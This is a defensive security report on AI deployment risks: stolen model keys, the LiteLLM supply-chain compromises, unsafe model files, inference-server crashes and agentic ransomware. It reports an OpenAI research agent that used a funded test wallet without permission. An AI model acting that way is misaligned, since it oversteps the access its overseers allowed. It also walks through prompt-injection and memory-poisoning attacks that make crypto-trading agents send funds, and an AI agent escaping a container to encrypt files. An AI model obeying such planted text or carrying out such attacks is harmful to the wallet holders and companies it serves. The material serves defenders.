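Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. The sessions came from several groups, as Cohen and Fogel state in their longer report, so the total does not measure the size of this one business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was mapping MCP servers. The total does show that an exposed server without a login will attract frequent visits.

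Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes real victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), Google reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and a total of $1 million for some victims before they cut off the access. A subheading in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says bills reach $100,000 "in minutes", which is much faster than the rate David gives. These are severe cases and don't indicate a typical loss.

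Google also describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. A reseller can make money at such prices because someone else pays for the models. If a thief resold $24,000 worth of usage on Tidewell's account at the discounts Pillar found, the thief would collect between $9,600 and $14,400. Tidewell would still owe the full $24,000 unless the provider waived it.

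### Agents that can move funds

Tidewell's assistant can only look up claims. Some agents can pay people, trade or send cryptocurrency, and an attacker may be able to use them to steal without taking over the framework.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested this on ElizaOS in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025). ElizaOS is a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. A wallet has a private key, a secret used to sign each transfer as proof that the owner authorised it. ElizaOS keeps this key from the language model, which only chooses an action. A plugin then signs and sends the transfer.

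The researchers, mostly at Princeton University, connected an agent to an account on X and gave it a wallet. When asked in a reply on X to send a small amount of cryptocurrency to another address, the agent did so, first on a test network and then with real funds. The private key never leaked, and the researchers didn't need to break into anything.

Marking text from X as untrusted data, and telling the model not to follow instructions in it, stopped this simple attack but not one that used the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored its conversations in one database and used them as context on every platform. On Discord, a chat service, an attacker sent a message containing an invented conversation about where to send funds, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When someone on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent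 the funds to the attacker's address.

In another test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's memory database. An attacker would first need write access to the database, for example through a break-in or a misconfigured permission. The result was the same, but a company would need a different fix.

| Case | What was compromised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply on X (experiment) | Only the agent's input | The agent sent real funds to the researchers' second account |
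| Invented conversation on Discord (experiment) | Only the input at first, then the agent's stored memory | The agent redirected a later transfer on a test network |
| Edited memory database (experiment) | Part of the framework's storage | The agent redirected a transfer on a test network |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 (theft) | Only the agents' input | An attacker took tokens worth $150,000–200,000 |

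Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark with more than 150 tasks, such as transferring tokens or voting on how a fund spends its money. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a strong model at the time. Planting false memories still worked in 55.1% of attempts on the most advanced model in the study. These models are now old, so the rates may be very different today. The benchmark put the false memory straight into the model's context, so 55.1% is the success rate once an attacker has planted it.

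Additional training helped much more than warnings in the prompt. On a smaller set of one-step tasks, it reduced successful attacks on one model from about 103 out of 121 to two. Even so, an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, because a single transfer might empty the wallet.

In a similar theft in May 2026, an attacker sent a Morse code message on X to manipulate two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker did not obtain the wallet's private key.

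Bankrbot's developer said that an earlier version ignored replies from Grok, to prevent one model from passing malicious instructions to another, but that a complete rewrite had left out this rule. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the developer has since restored a stricter version of the rule. The final loss is unclear. A group representing the token's holders said that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

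An agent can also misuse a wallet without any attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a trading app in June. After it failed to get free test tokens, it used a funded test wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but a transfer limit would help here too, because it restricts a payment regardless of who or what started it.

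### Comparing the controls

Each main control limits a different part of the loss, and an intruder can get around each one in a different way.

| Control | What it limits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | How long a copied key works | The intruder is still inside and can get the next key |
| Separate keys for each application | How many applications one stolen key affects | The intruder takes over the gateway that holds them all |
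| Spending caps | The size of the bill | The intruder can raise the cap, or uses up the budget |
| Signing outside the framework | Theft of the signing key | The signer accepts any transfer that the framework requests |
| Approval of transfers | Payments to the wrong person or for the wrong amount | The approver sees false details, or approves without looking |

A key that expires after an hour is worth little to a reseller who needs steady access. If a thief could spend $400 an hour with such a key, the loss would be at most $400. That limit would not have held in the LiteLLM intrusion, because the attackers had installed a way to return.

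Suppose a thief steals Tidewell's provider key, which doesn't expire, at 6 p.m. on a Friday and spends $400 an hour until staff notice at 6 a.m. on Monday. Tidewell loses $24,000 over those 60 hours. A spending cap reduces the loss, but the period it covers matters as well as the amount. In the following table, the thief gets the whole budget each time.

| Cap on the key | Loss over the weekend |
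|---|---|
| None | $24,000 |
| $15,000 per calendar month | $15,000, reached after 37.5 hours |
| $500 per calendar day | $2,000, because the theft touches four dates |
| $500 in any 24 hours | $1,500 |

A monthly cap of $15,000 allows the same total spending over 30 days as a rolling daily cap of $500, but in this example it permits ten times the loss. The rolling cap can also lock out Tidewell's staff. Once the thief exhausts the $500 in 75 minutes, staff can't use the provider's models for almost 23 hours. When the budget becomes available again, the thief's automated requests may use it up before anyone else can. If that continues all weekend, Tidewell loses $1,500 and part of its assistant stays down.

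Separate keys reduce this problem. If the document assistant and the nightly indexing of policies each have their own key and cap, a thief with the indexing key can't use up the assistant's budget. An alert at half the cap would also help, but only if someone is on duty on Friday evening to respond. In this example, it would arrive after about 38 minutes, early enough to cancel the key before it stops working for everyone.

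The cap must also be somewhere the thief can't avoid it. Microsoft advises companies to give each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. This works well if an application leaks its virtual key, because that key works only through the gateway. But a thief who has the real provider key can call the provider directly, bypassing the gateway's limits, and someone with the master key may be able to raise those limits or create new virtual keys. Tidewell therefore also needs a cap at the provider, on an account that the gateway can't administer.

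An administrator can test each spending cap by setting it to one dollar on a test key and sending requests until they cost more than that. If the requests keep going through, the setting may only send a warning. The test will also show any delay in counting. If an attacker is spending $400 an hour, a 15-minute delay adds $100 to the loss.

Caps on model spending don't limit cryptocurrency mining. A miner on a machine that Tidewell already rents may add nothing to the bill, and the charge for a new machine appears on the cloud bill, not the model provider's. The gateway's role should not have permission to start machines. The training jobs on Ray may need that permission, but Tidewell can limit the number and type of machines their role may start. Restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations would also make it harder for a miner to reach its mining pool.

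Payments need more careful controls, because keeping the signing key outside the framework did not prevent the theft through Bankrbot or the transfers from ElizaOS. In both cases, the signing software did what the agent requested. Keeping the key separate still helps, because an intruder who takes over a framework that holds the key can copy it and use it anywhere. But the signer must also check each transfer against rules that the framework can't change. CryptoSlate lists three that Bankrbot lacked: a list of permitted recipients, a spending limit and confirmation by a person. Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* also argues that the wallet should enforce spending limits, because a model can ignore a limit in its prompt.

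The same applies to approval. Patlan and colleagues told the model to ask the user before any financial transaction, but attacks that planted false memories often still succeeded, especially when the memories were persuasive. The model was responsible for asking, so an attacker who misled it could also stop it from asking. This is evidence against relying on a prompt to enforce approval, but not against using a separate program that refuses to send money until a person has confirmed.

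If Tidewell wanted its assistant to pay claims, it could keep the bank credentials in a separate payment service. The assistant would send only a claim number and an amount. The service would look up the customer's bank account in its own records, so a planted memory could not change the recipient, and it would pay no more than an employee had approved for that claim. It would also need a daily limit on total payments, since a thief can divide one large payment into many small ones. A person would have to approve any change to a customer's bank account, and should check the details on the payment service's own screen rather than in the assistant's summary.

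These rules can disappear when someone rewrites the software, as Bankrbot's did. Before each release, Tidewell's developers should have the assistant request one payment above the approved amount and another on a claim whose bank account has just changed. If the payment service sends either payment, they should stop the release.

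## Keeping malware from spreading through packages, model files and updates

Tidewell can limit its own payments and keys, but those limits don't protect the brokers who load its adapter or the other companies that install the same packages. Malware can reach these brokers and companies by three main routes.

- *A package.* The attacker steals the right to publish a popular package and releases a version that contains malware. Companies then install it as a routine update.
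- *A model file.* Some model files can run code when a program opens them, so everyone who loads a tampered copy runs the attacker's code.
- *The application itself.* The attacker takes over an assistant and uses it to give its users malicious links, files or scripts.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on the LiteLLM package began with Trivy, a program made by Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run Trivy in a *build pipeline*, the automated series of steps that tests, packages and publishes their software. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels, or tags, of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. Developers who requested an older version by its tag therefore got the malicious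 code too.

LiteLLM ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, in its pipeline without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment contained publishing credentials that did not expire. Trivy could therefore read LiteLLM's token for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which most Python programmers install packages, even though a scanner does not need to publish anything. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe that the malicious version of Trivy gave the attackers that token.

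Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says the token was stolen on 24 March, on a machine run by GitHub, but Dholakia and Jaff say the pipeline ran on a different service, CircleCI. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP LiteLLM PyPI supply chain attack* reports that the attackers registered an imitation of LiteLLM's web domain on the afternoon of 23 March. If so, they had chosen LiteLLM as a target by the day before Snyk's date, and may already have had the token.

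At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The attackers did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

The two versions started the malware differently, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file. Python reads these files whenever it starts, to locate packages, and executes any line that begins with an import command. An engineer could therefore trigger the malware by running a script that never used LiteLLM.

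According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment settings, keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. Mozilla.ai's blog article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* adds cryptocurrency wallets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to the imitation domain. It also installed a way to survive a restart, according to NHS Digital, so removing the package did not necessarily remove the malware.

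A programming error in the malware exposed the attack. The malware started Python processes that each read the .pth file and started more, until the machine crashed. Researchers at FutureSearch found the cause at 11:48. Integrity360 reports that the attackers then flooded the public discussion on GitHub with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but that can't be right if FutureSearch discovered them 69 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would be until about 13:11, and NHS Digital gives an end time of 13:38. The end time matters to anyone searching old build records, because the scripts LiteLLM published for this cover only jobs that started by 12:44 by default. A company should extend the search to 16:00, the end of the period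 in LiteLLM's advice.

### Counting downloads, victims and stolen credentials

LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai. That figure covers every version and includes repeat installations by the same build machine. PyPI reports just over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been about 258,000 installations of all versions during the attack. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

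The 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because one company can account for thousands of downloads, and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the gateway module.

The security company CloudSEK (2026) announced in August that the attack had "potentially impacted" more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. Some news reports dropped the word "potentially". In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, CloudSEK cautioned that the figures measure exposure and "should not be read as proof" that attackers compromised every organisation listed.

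The number of pipelines is also doubtful because of how CloudSEK may have counted them. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of 433,909 stolen files that another company, Hudson Rock, examined. Of those files, 118,829 came from build machines, and Hudson Rock linked these to 2,488 business domains. If CloudSEK worked from the same archive, it may have counted every file as a pipeline.

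Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* refers to 500,000 stolen credentials, but that figure seems to have started as an estimate of data exfiltrations. Soon after the attack, BleepingComputer, in a report reproduced by Fixed Intel, wrote that its sources put the number of exfiltrations at about 500,000, many of them duplicates, but that it could not confirm this. One exfiltration is one delivery of data to the attackers, and may contain dozens of credentials or none. Because version 1.82.8 ran at every Python start, one machine could send the same data repeatedly.

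Australian police later gave a similar figure of more than half a million credentials, but it covered all of TeamPCP's attacks. Nobody has published a reliable count for LiteLLM alone.

A week after the attack, Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not say at the time whether its breach was connected to that claim, or whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. Its statement is good evidence that it was breached through LiteLLM, but the four-terabyte figure comes only from Lapsus$, which makes money when victims believe its claims.

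### The arrests and the second attack

On 27 August 2026, the Australian Federal Police announced that they had charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, as alleged members of TeamPCP. The FBI called one of them the group's alleged leader. ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026) transcribes the press conference, where police estimated that the group's malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of at least 300 GB of data. They put the victims' clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. No court has yet tested these allegations and estimates.

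Arresting two alleged TeamPCP hackers could not stop others from using the group's method. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a loose community whose members steal developers' credentials through one package and use them to tamper with others. The source code of its self-spreading program appeared online in May. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever used that program for the largest supply-chain attack, measured by downloads of the compromised packages.

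On 21 October, an attacker whom LiteLLM has not named released another malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the release to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published on 27 May. Staff soon removed the file containing the key and noted that they had to revoke it, but nobody did. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter an experimental platform for AI coding agents. There the attacker found a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full rights, and later used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

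The attacker redirected LiteLLM's release pipeline to a malicious copy of the code, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish more often.

PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 for about an hour and three-quarters. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that it ran every time Python started, as version 1.82.8 did, and also installed a backdoor. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use, so a company that waited until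 the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late.

### Testing six controls against both attacks

Most of the usual controls would have helped in March. Fewer would have helped in October, when the attacker controlled LiteLLM's own release process.

| Control | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Protects users who did not change their pins during the attack | The same |
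| Three-day waiting period | Keeps out both malicious versions | Keeps out the malicious version |
| Short-lived publishing rights | Leave no lasting token for Trivy to steal | No help |
| Signatures | Can reveal that a release bypassed the pipeline | No help, because the pipeline signed the malware |
| Component inventory | Finds affected systems afterwards | The same |
| Isolated build steps | Keep the publishing token away from Trivy | Little help against an owner's token |

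A *pin* tells the installer to accept only one exact version. A *hash* is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which lets the installer reject an altered file. LiteLLM's official container image was safe in March because it used pinned packages.

Hashes are particularly important for anything identified by a tag, because the tag's owner can point it at a different file. In October, even the tag "main-stable" pointed to an infected container image, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). Tidewell should therefore identify its images by hash. It should also pin its packages' dependencies, since LiteLLM is often installed as part of another framework. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for recording installed packages, saves versions but no hashes.

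Pinning a version does not show that it is safe. A developer who updated Tidewell's pins at 11:00 on 24 March would have pinned the malware along with its correct hash. A waiting period reduces this risk by making the installer ignore very new releases. PyPI gives three days as an example. TeamPCP's malicious versions of another package, telnyx, were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes on 27 March, so a three-day wait would have been long enough to avoid that attack and both attacks on LiteLLM.

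But a waiting period works only if someone else notices the malware first. Security researchers scan new packages for PyPI, so the first warning doesn't have to come from a victim. In March, the first warning came from a crash the attackers hadn't intended, and better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Waiting also delays urgent fixes. Attackers exploited one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its advisory, so a three-day wait would be too long. LiteLLM (2026) warns that AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack, and it is setting up a private registry to give early access to its most important fixes. Everyone else will get those fixes at the same time as attackers. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. Tidewell should do the same after checking that the new release matches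 a published advisory.

LiteLLM's maintainers could have made the March token useless to a thief by using PyPI's *Trusted Publishers* system. Under this system, PyPI agrees in advance to accept releases from a particular pipeline and gives that pipeline a token that soon expires. The maintainers adopted it after the attack. They also decided to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, because a malicious step inside the publishing job could still use the token before it expires.

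Users of a package can also isolate their build machines. If Tidewell's build machine had held no valuable credentials and had been allowed to connect only to approved destinations, the malware would have had little to steal and nowhere to send it.

Neither change stopped the October attacker, who had an owner's rights over the pipeline. Signatures failed for the same reason. A signature proves that the holder of a certain key approved a particular file. In March, the attackers bypassed the pipeline, so an installer that required proof of origin could have rejected their packages. In October, according to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so checking the signature would not have exposed it.

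LiteLLM has since moved to keyless signing, which replaces the stored key with proof of which pipeline produced a release. This leaves no stored key for a thief to copy, but a hijacked pipeline would still produce a valid signature.

Revoking the exposed key in May would have prevented the October attack. Giving the agent platform a token that could only propose code changes would have made the attack much harder. The office device might have delayed the attacker, but Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule requiring it. Release approval therefore needs to depend on a system that the owner's GitHub account cannot change.

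An inventory lists every component and version inside a program. It doesn't prevent an attack, but with one, Tidewell could have checked within minutes on 24 March whether its Langflow or Ray images contained LiteLLM. The inventory has to cover past builds as well as current machines, because a temporary build machine may have installed the malware, had its credentials stolen and disappeared ten minutes later. A list of what is installed today would not include that machine.

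### Why loading a model can run code

Python programs often save objects in a format called *pickle*. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can name any Python function available on the machine and call it with values from the file. Developers like this flexibility because it lets them save almost anything, but whoever made the file can choose a function that runs operating-system commands.

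The program follows these instructions while it loads the file, before anyone asks the model a question. The rest of the file can contain a normal model, so the user may notice nothing.

Since version 2.6 (January 2025), PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has by default restricted what a pickle file may call. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file run code even with the option on.

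The *safetensors* format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader only has to read data. The file begins with a list of the model's arrays of numbers, giving each one's name, type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. To run code through such a file, an attacker would need to find a programming error in the loader.

The safetensors format does not protect a model's weights from tampering. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, Mithril Security edited an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. Tidewell's brokers can detect whether an adapter was altered after release if Tidewell sends them the original's hash through a separate channel. If an intruder changed the adapter before Tidewell calculated the hash, only testing the model's answers might reveal the change, and tests can't cover every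 question.

Some models also need their own Python code to load. The Transformers library from Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of models, runs such code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect a user who has turned on this setting. Tidewell should refuse these models by default. If it needs one, a developer should review the code and pin that exact revision.

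Attackers can also hide malicious instructions in a model's *chat template*, which arranges messages in the form the model expects and can contain simple programming steps. GGUF, a format that Ollama and similar programs use, can store the template in the same file as the weights. A flaw in the library llama-cpp-python, CVE-2024-34359, let a malicious template run code on the user's machine. Even when the software limits what a template can do, the template can add hidden instructions to every prompt.

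### How common are harmful model files?

Counts of unsafe model files can include harmless ones. In April 2025, Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's collection, reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, after scanning 4.47 million model versions. A file may be flagged as suspicious only because it uses a function that an attacker could also use. In 2024, JFrog found about a hundred models that it judged to be truly malicious. Neither figure measures how many people loaded the files.

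Attackers can also evade the scanners. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were deliberately broken. The malicious instructions came first, so Python ran them before reaching the error, but Hugging Face's scanner did not flag the files as unsafe. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

*PickleBall*, a 2025 study of safer ways to load pickle files, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format, so banning it would have kept many users from loading models they wanted.

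Tidewell trains its own adapter and can save it as safetensors. If it needs someone else's pickle file, it can convert the file to safetensors on a temporary machine with no credentials and no network connection, then delete the machine. An administrator can test the inference server with a pickle file that only creates an empty marker file. If the marker appears, the server runs code from model files.

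### When the assistant infects its users

An intruder in Tidewell's workflow builder could spread malware to the company's staff and brokers without tampering with any package or model. They could change the system prompt so that the assistant tells brokers to install a new "policy viewer" and gives them a link to malware. Brokers would have little reason to doubt advice from a tool they use every day.

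The intruder could also add a script to the assistant's web page. The script would run in every visitor's browser and could read their conversations or send requests under their accounts. If the page treats a model's reply as web code instead of plain text, an attacker might do the same through prompt injection, without controlling the server. Limits on how much data can leave the server are unlikely to help, because a link or short script is no larger than an ordinary reply.

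Tidewell can store the page's files where the workflow builder doesn't have permission to change them, and display replies as text. A separate web server in front of the builder can add a *content security policy*, which tells the browser where it may load scripts from. If the builder set this policy itself, an intruder could remove it. The same server could block links to sites outside an approved list, if every reply passes through it.

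An administrator can check these controls by having a test workflow return a harmless script and a link to an unapproved site. The script should appear as text, and the link should not open. These controls would not stop an intruder from making the assistant give false information in plain text, such as a fraudster's telephone number for urgent claims. Brokers should confirm any request to install software or change payment details through a contact they already have.

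## Keeping the service running and its models recoverable

An attacker can stop Tidewell's assistant without infecting anyone, and sometimes without breaking in. The assistant needs a running inference server, enough computing power, working accounts with outside providers, and its stored models and data, and losing any one of these can stop it.

| How the service is lost | What the attacker needs | Does this take control of the framework? |
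|---|---|---|
| Too many costly requests | A way to send requests | No |
| A crash caused by malformed input | A way to get one request to the server | No |
| Computing power taken by an intruder | The ability to run code on the machines | Yes |
| A provider account exhausted or suspended | A stolen key, or heavy use of the assistant itself | No, but control makes it easier to steal the key |
| Data deleted or encrypted | Permission to change the stored files | Usually, although a stolen storage credential is enough |

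A restart normally restores service after a crash, and a provider can reopen an account. Tidewell can recover deleted data only if it has another copy, so it needs backups for the last cause and different measures for the other four.

### One request can be enough

The inference server vLLM had a serious flaw in 2026 that let users crash it. Users normally send vLLM a prompt as text, but it can also accept the numbers into which a model converts text. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) reports that a prompt made only of these numbers could fail an internal check and shut down the whole server if the model used M-RoPE, a method of tracking position found in some models that handle images. The sender needed permission to use the model but no other rights. The flaw affects versions from 0.12.0 up to, but not including, 0.24.0.

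An attacker can turn such a crash into a long outage. If Tidewell's server takes two minutes to restart and reload its model, 30 requests an hour could keep it down almost continuously, and a rate limit of 60 requests a minute would never block them. Automatic retries can also spread the crash, because the gateway may resend the failed request to another server and crash that one too. Tidewell should set its gateway to drop a request that was running when a server crashed.

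The person who causes the crash may not have an account. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes how a one-pixel image could crash vLLM when it ran the Idefics3 vision model. If Tidewell used that model to examine damage photos, a claimant could stop the assistant by attaching such an image to a claim.

Restricting who can connect to the server helps with some of these flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes another vLLM crash that cuts off every user until someone restarts the affected part of the server. Attackers could trigger the crash without logging in, through an interface meant for other programs, so Red Hat advises companies to allow only trusted machines to connect. Tidewell could let only its gateway reach vLLM, and have the gateway reject any kind of input the assistant doesn't use. This would also block prompts made of numbers, but not the single-pixel image if the assistant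 accepts photographs.

Other requests are valid but use too many resources. vLLM lets users request several answers to one prompt, and Corgea's *vLLM* describes a flaw (CVE-2026-34756) in which the server did not limit how many. A single request, sent without a login, could exhaust the server's memory. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-71486* reports a similar problem in versions before 0.26.0, where a logged-in program could send the server an unlimited amount of text.

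Counting requests is therefore a poor way to measure load. Suppose Tidewell's server can generate 2,000 tokens a second. Sixty ordinary requests a minute, with replies of 300 tokens each, would use 15% of its capacity. One request for 100 answers of 4,000 tokens each would occupy the whole server for 200 seconds. Tidewell should limit the length of the prompt and of each answer, as well as the number of answers per request, and check these limits before the model runs.

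### The June attack on a production database

An attack in late June 2026 caused a much more lasting loss. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes how an attacker entered a Langflow server, then encrypted and deleted data on a separate production server. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker. Clark calls this the first documented case of agentic ransomware, an extortion attack carried out by an AI agent.

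The agent entered through CVE-2025-3248, the missing login on Langflow's code-checking endpoint. It searched the server for provider keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, and copied Langflow's database. It then scanned the internal network and found a file store that still had its default password. The store contained backups and machine-learning files, and the agent took a credentials file from it. To keep its access, the agent set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

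The production server ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for a company's other programs. The agent logged in to the database as root, with full rights. Clark did not see the agent find the password on the Langflow server and says its origin is unknown. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* concludes that a person got the password from an earlier break-in. That is plausible, but neither account offers direct evidence of one.

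The agent made an encrypted copy of all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos and deleted the originals. It also deleted the table where Nacos keeps earlier versions, so the items couldn't be restored from its built-in history. Programs that depend on configuration items may not start without them.

The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once but never saved it. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the settings even by paying. This may be slightly too strong, because the agent could read what its programs displayed, so a record of its session might contain the key. The agent also sent the key to the database as part of a command, and some databases log such commands, so a victim should preserve the database logs before rebuilding the server. But victims can't rely on an attacker leaving the key behind, and this agent went on to delete entire databases, which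 no key could restore.

According to a comment in its code, the agent had already backed up this data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of that. If the comment was false, the attacker had nothing to give back for a ransom.

### Did an AI agent run the attack?

Clark gives four reasons for concluding that a language model ran the operation. These reasons support different parts of the conclusion, although the studies describe them as independent.

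The agent's programs contained long comments in ordinary language, including reasons for deleting one database before another. People rarely write such comments in code they will use only once, while language models often do. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weak evidence that it was in charge, because a person could have asked a chatbot for each program and pasted it in. Lumelsky and Elbaz noticed similar comments in the Ray attackers' scripts, though a person may have run that campaign.

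The speed of the corrections is better evidence. The agent created an administrator account in Nacos, but its login attempt failed at 19:34:36. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it deleted the account and created a new one, using a different method to prepare the password. The login worked 11 seconds after that. An ordinary script could have done this only if its author had foreseen this particular error, and a person would have struggled to write and send the correction in 31 seconds. The agent made other specific corrections too, for example when links between tables prevented it from deleting a database.

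Clark also reports that the attacker read text planted on the target and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could rule out an ordinary scanner, but not a person. Clark publishes neither the text nor the action, so outsiders can't check how convincing this evidence is.

The last piece of evidence is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is a well-known example from programmers' documentation, so a model might have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark acknowledges that the operator could have supplied it. Even if the address came from a model, that would add only to the evidence that a model wrote the note.

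The speed and the comments are strong evidence that an agent carried out most of the steps, but they do not show that it planned the attack. Clark told CyberScoop that a person set up the attacker's servers and chose the victim, which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of an operation "driven end-to-end" by a model. The security company Brandefense later wrote that the agent discovered its target during the operation, but Clark's statement contradicts this.

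*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks the operator was unskilled. A competent extortionist would have kept the key and given their own payment address. Walton's explanation fits the evidence as well as Clark's, and both could be true, since an unskilled person has the most to gain from an agent that can do the work.

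The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* pointed out in July that neither the victim, the police nor another security company had confirmed the case, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by a different security company, Bitdefender, in November 2026, describes a similar ransomware attack in which a person carried out some parts and an AI agent others. This makes it more believable that criminals use agents in this way, but it is also a reason for caution about JADEPUFFER, because clear signs of an agent in one part of an attack don't prove that it ran the rest.

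### ENCFORGE, ransomware for model files

In July, after Sysdig published its findings, the attacker returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links the two attacks mainly through the email address in both ransom notes. This time the attacker brought ENCFORGE, ransomware that looks for about 180 file types, including PyTorch checkpoints, safetensors and GGUF models, document indexes and common training data formats.

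ENCFORGE also lets its operator add file types, and its help text gives adapter files as an example. Whoever wrote it evidently had models in mind, whereas ordinary ransomware might encrypt a model only because it is on the same disk as other files.

Langflow ran in a container, which should have kept the agent away from the rest of the machine. But the container had access to Docker's control interface, as Kestra's did in the intrusion Microsoft investigated. A program with that access can use Docker to start another container with full rights over the host machine.

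The agent first tried to download ENCFORGE into the Langflow container and failed. It then wrote a series of scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before. After about five and a half minutes, it had a script that started a container with the host's entire disk attached and copied ENCFORGE to the host. The script ran ENCFORGE there, first to scan the disk without changing anything and then to encrypt the files. Finally, it counted the files that ENCFORGE had renamed.

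Clark does not publish that count. The Hacker News notes that the evidence shows an attempt to encrypt files, but not how many model files the attacker encrypted, if any. Clark also doesn't explain how ENCFORGE got into the container that the script copied it from, given that the download had failed.

Clark does not say whether the Langflow server was a decoy, but several details suggest that it was. Clark mentions the planted text and a "jail" (a closed-off environment) in which a stolen file was saved and recorded. The server also still had the same flaw when the attacker came back, after Sysdig had studied the first break-in and published an account of it. If the server was a decoy, the July attack shows what the attacker wanted to do to a company's models, but no company lost any. The database server in the June attack appears to have belonged to a real victim, whom Sysdig has not named.

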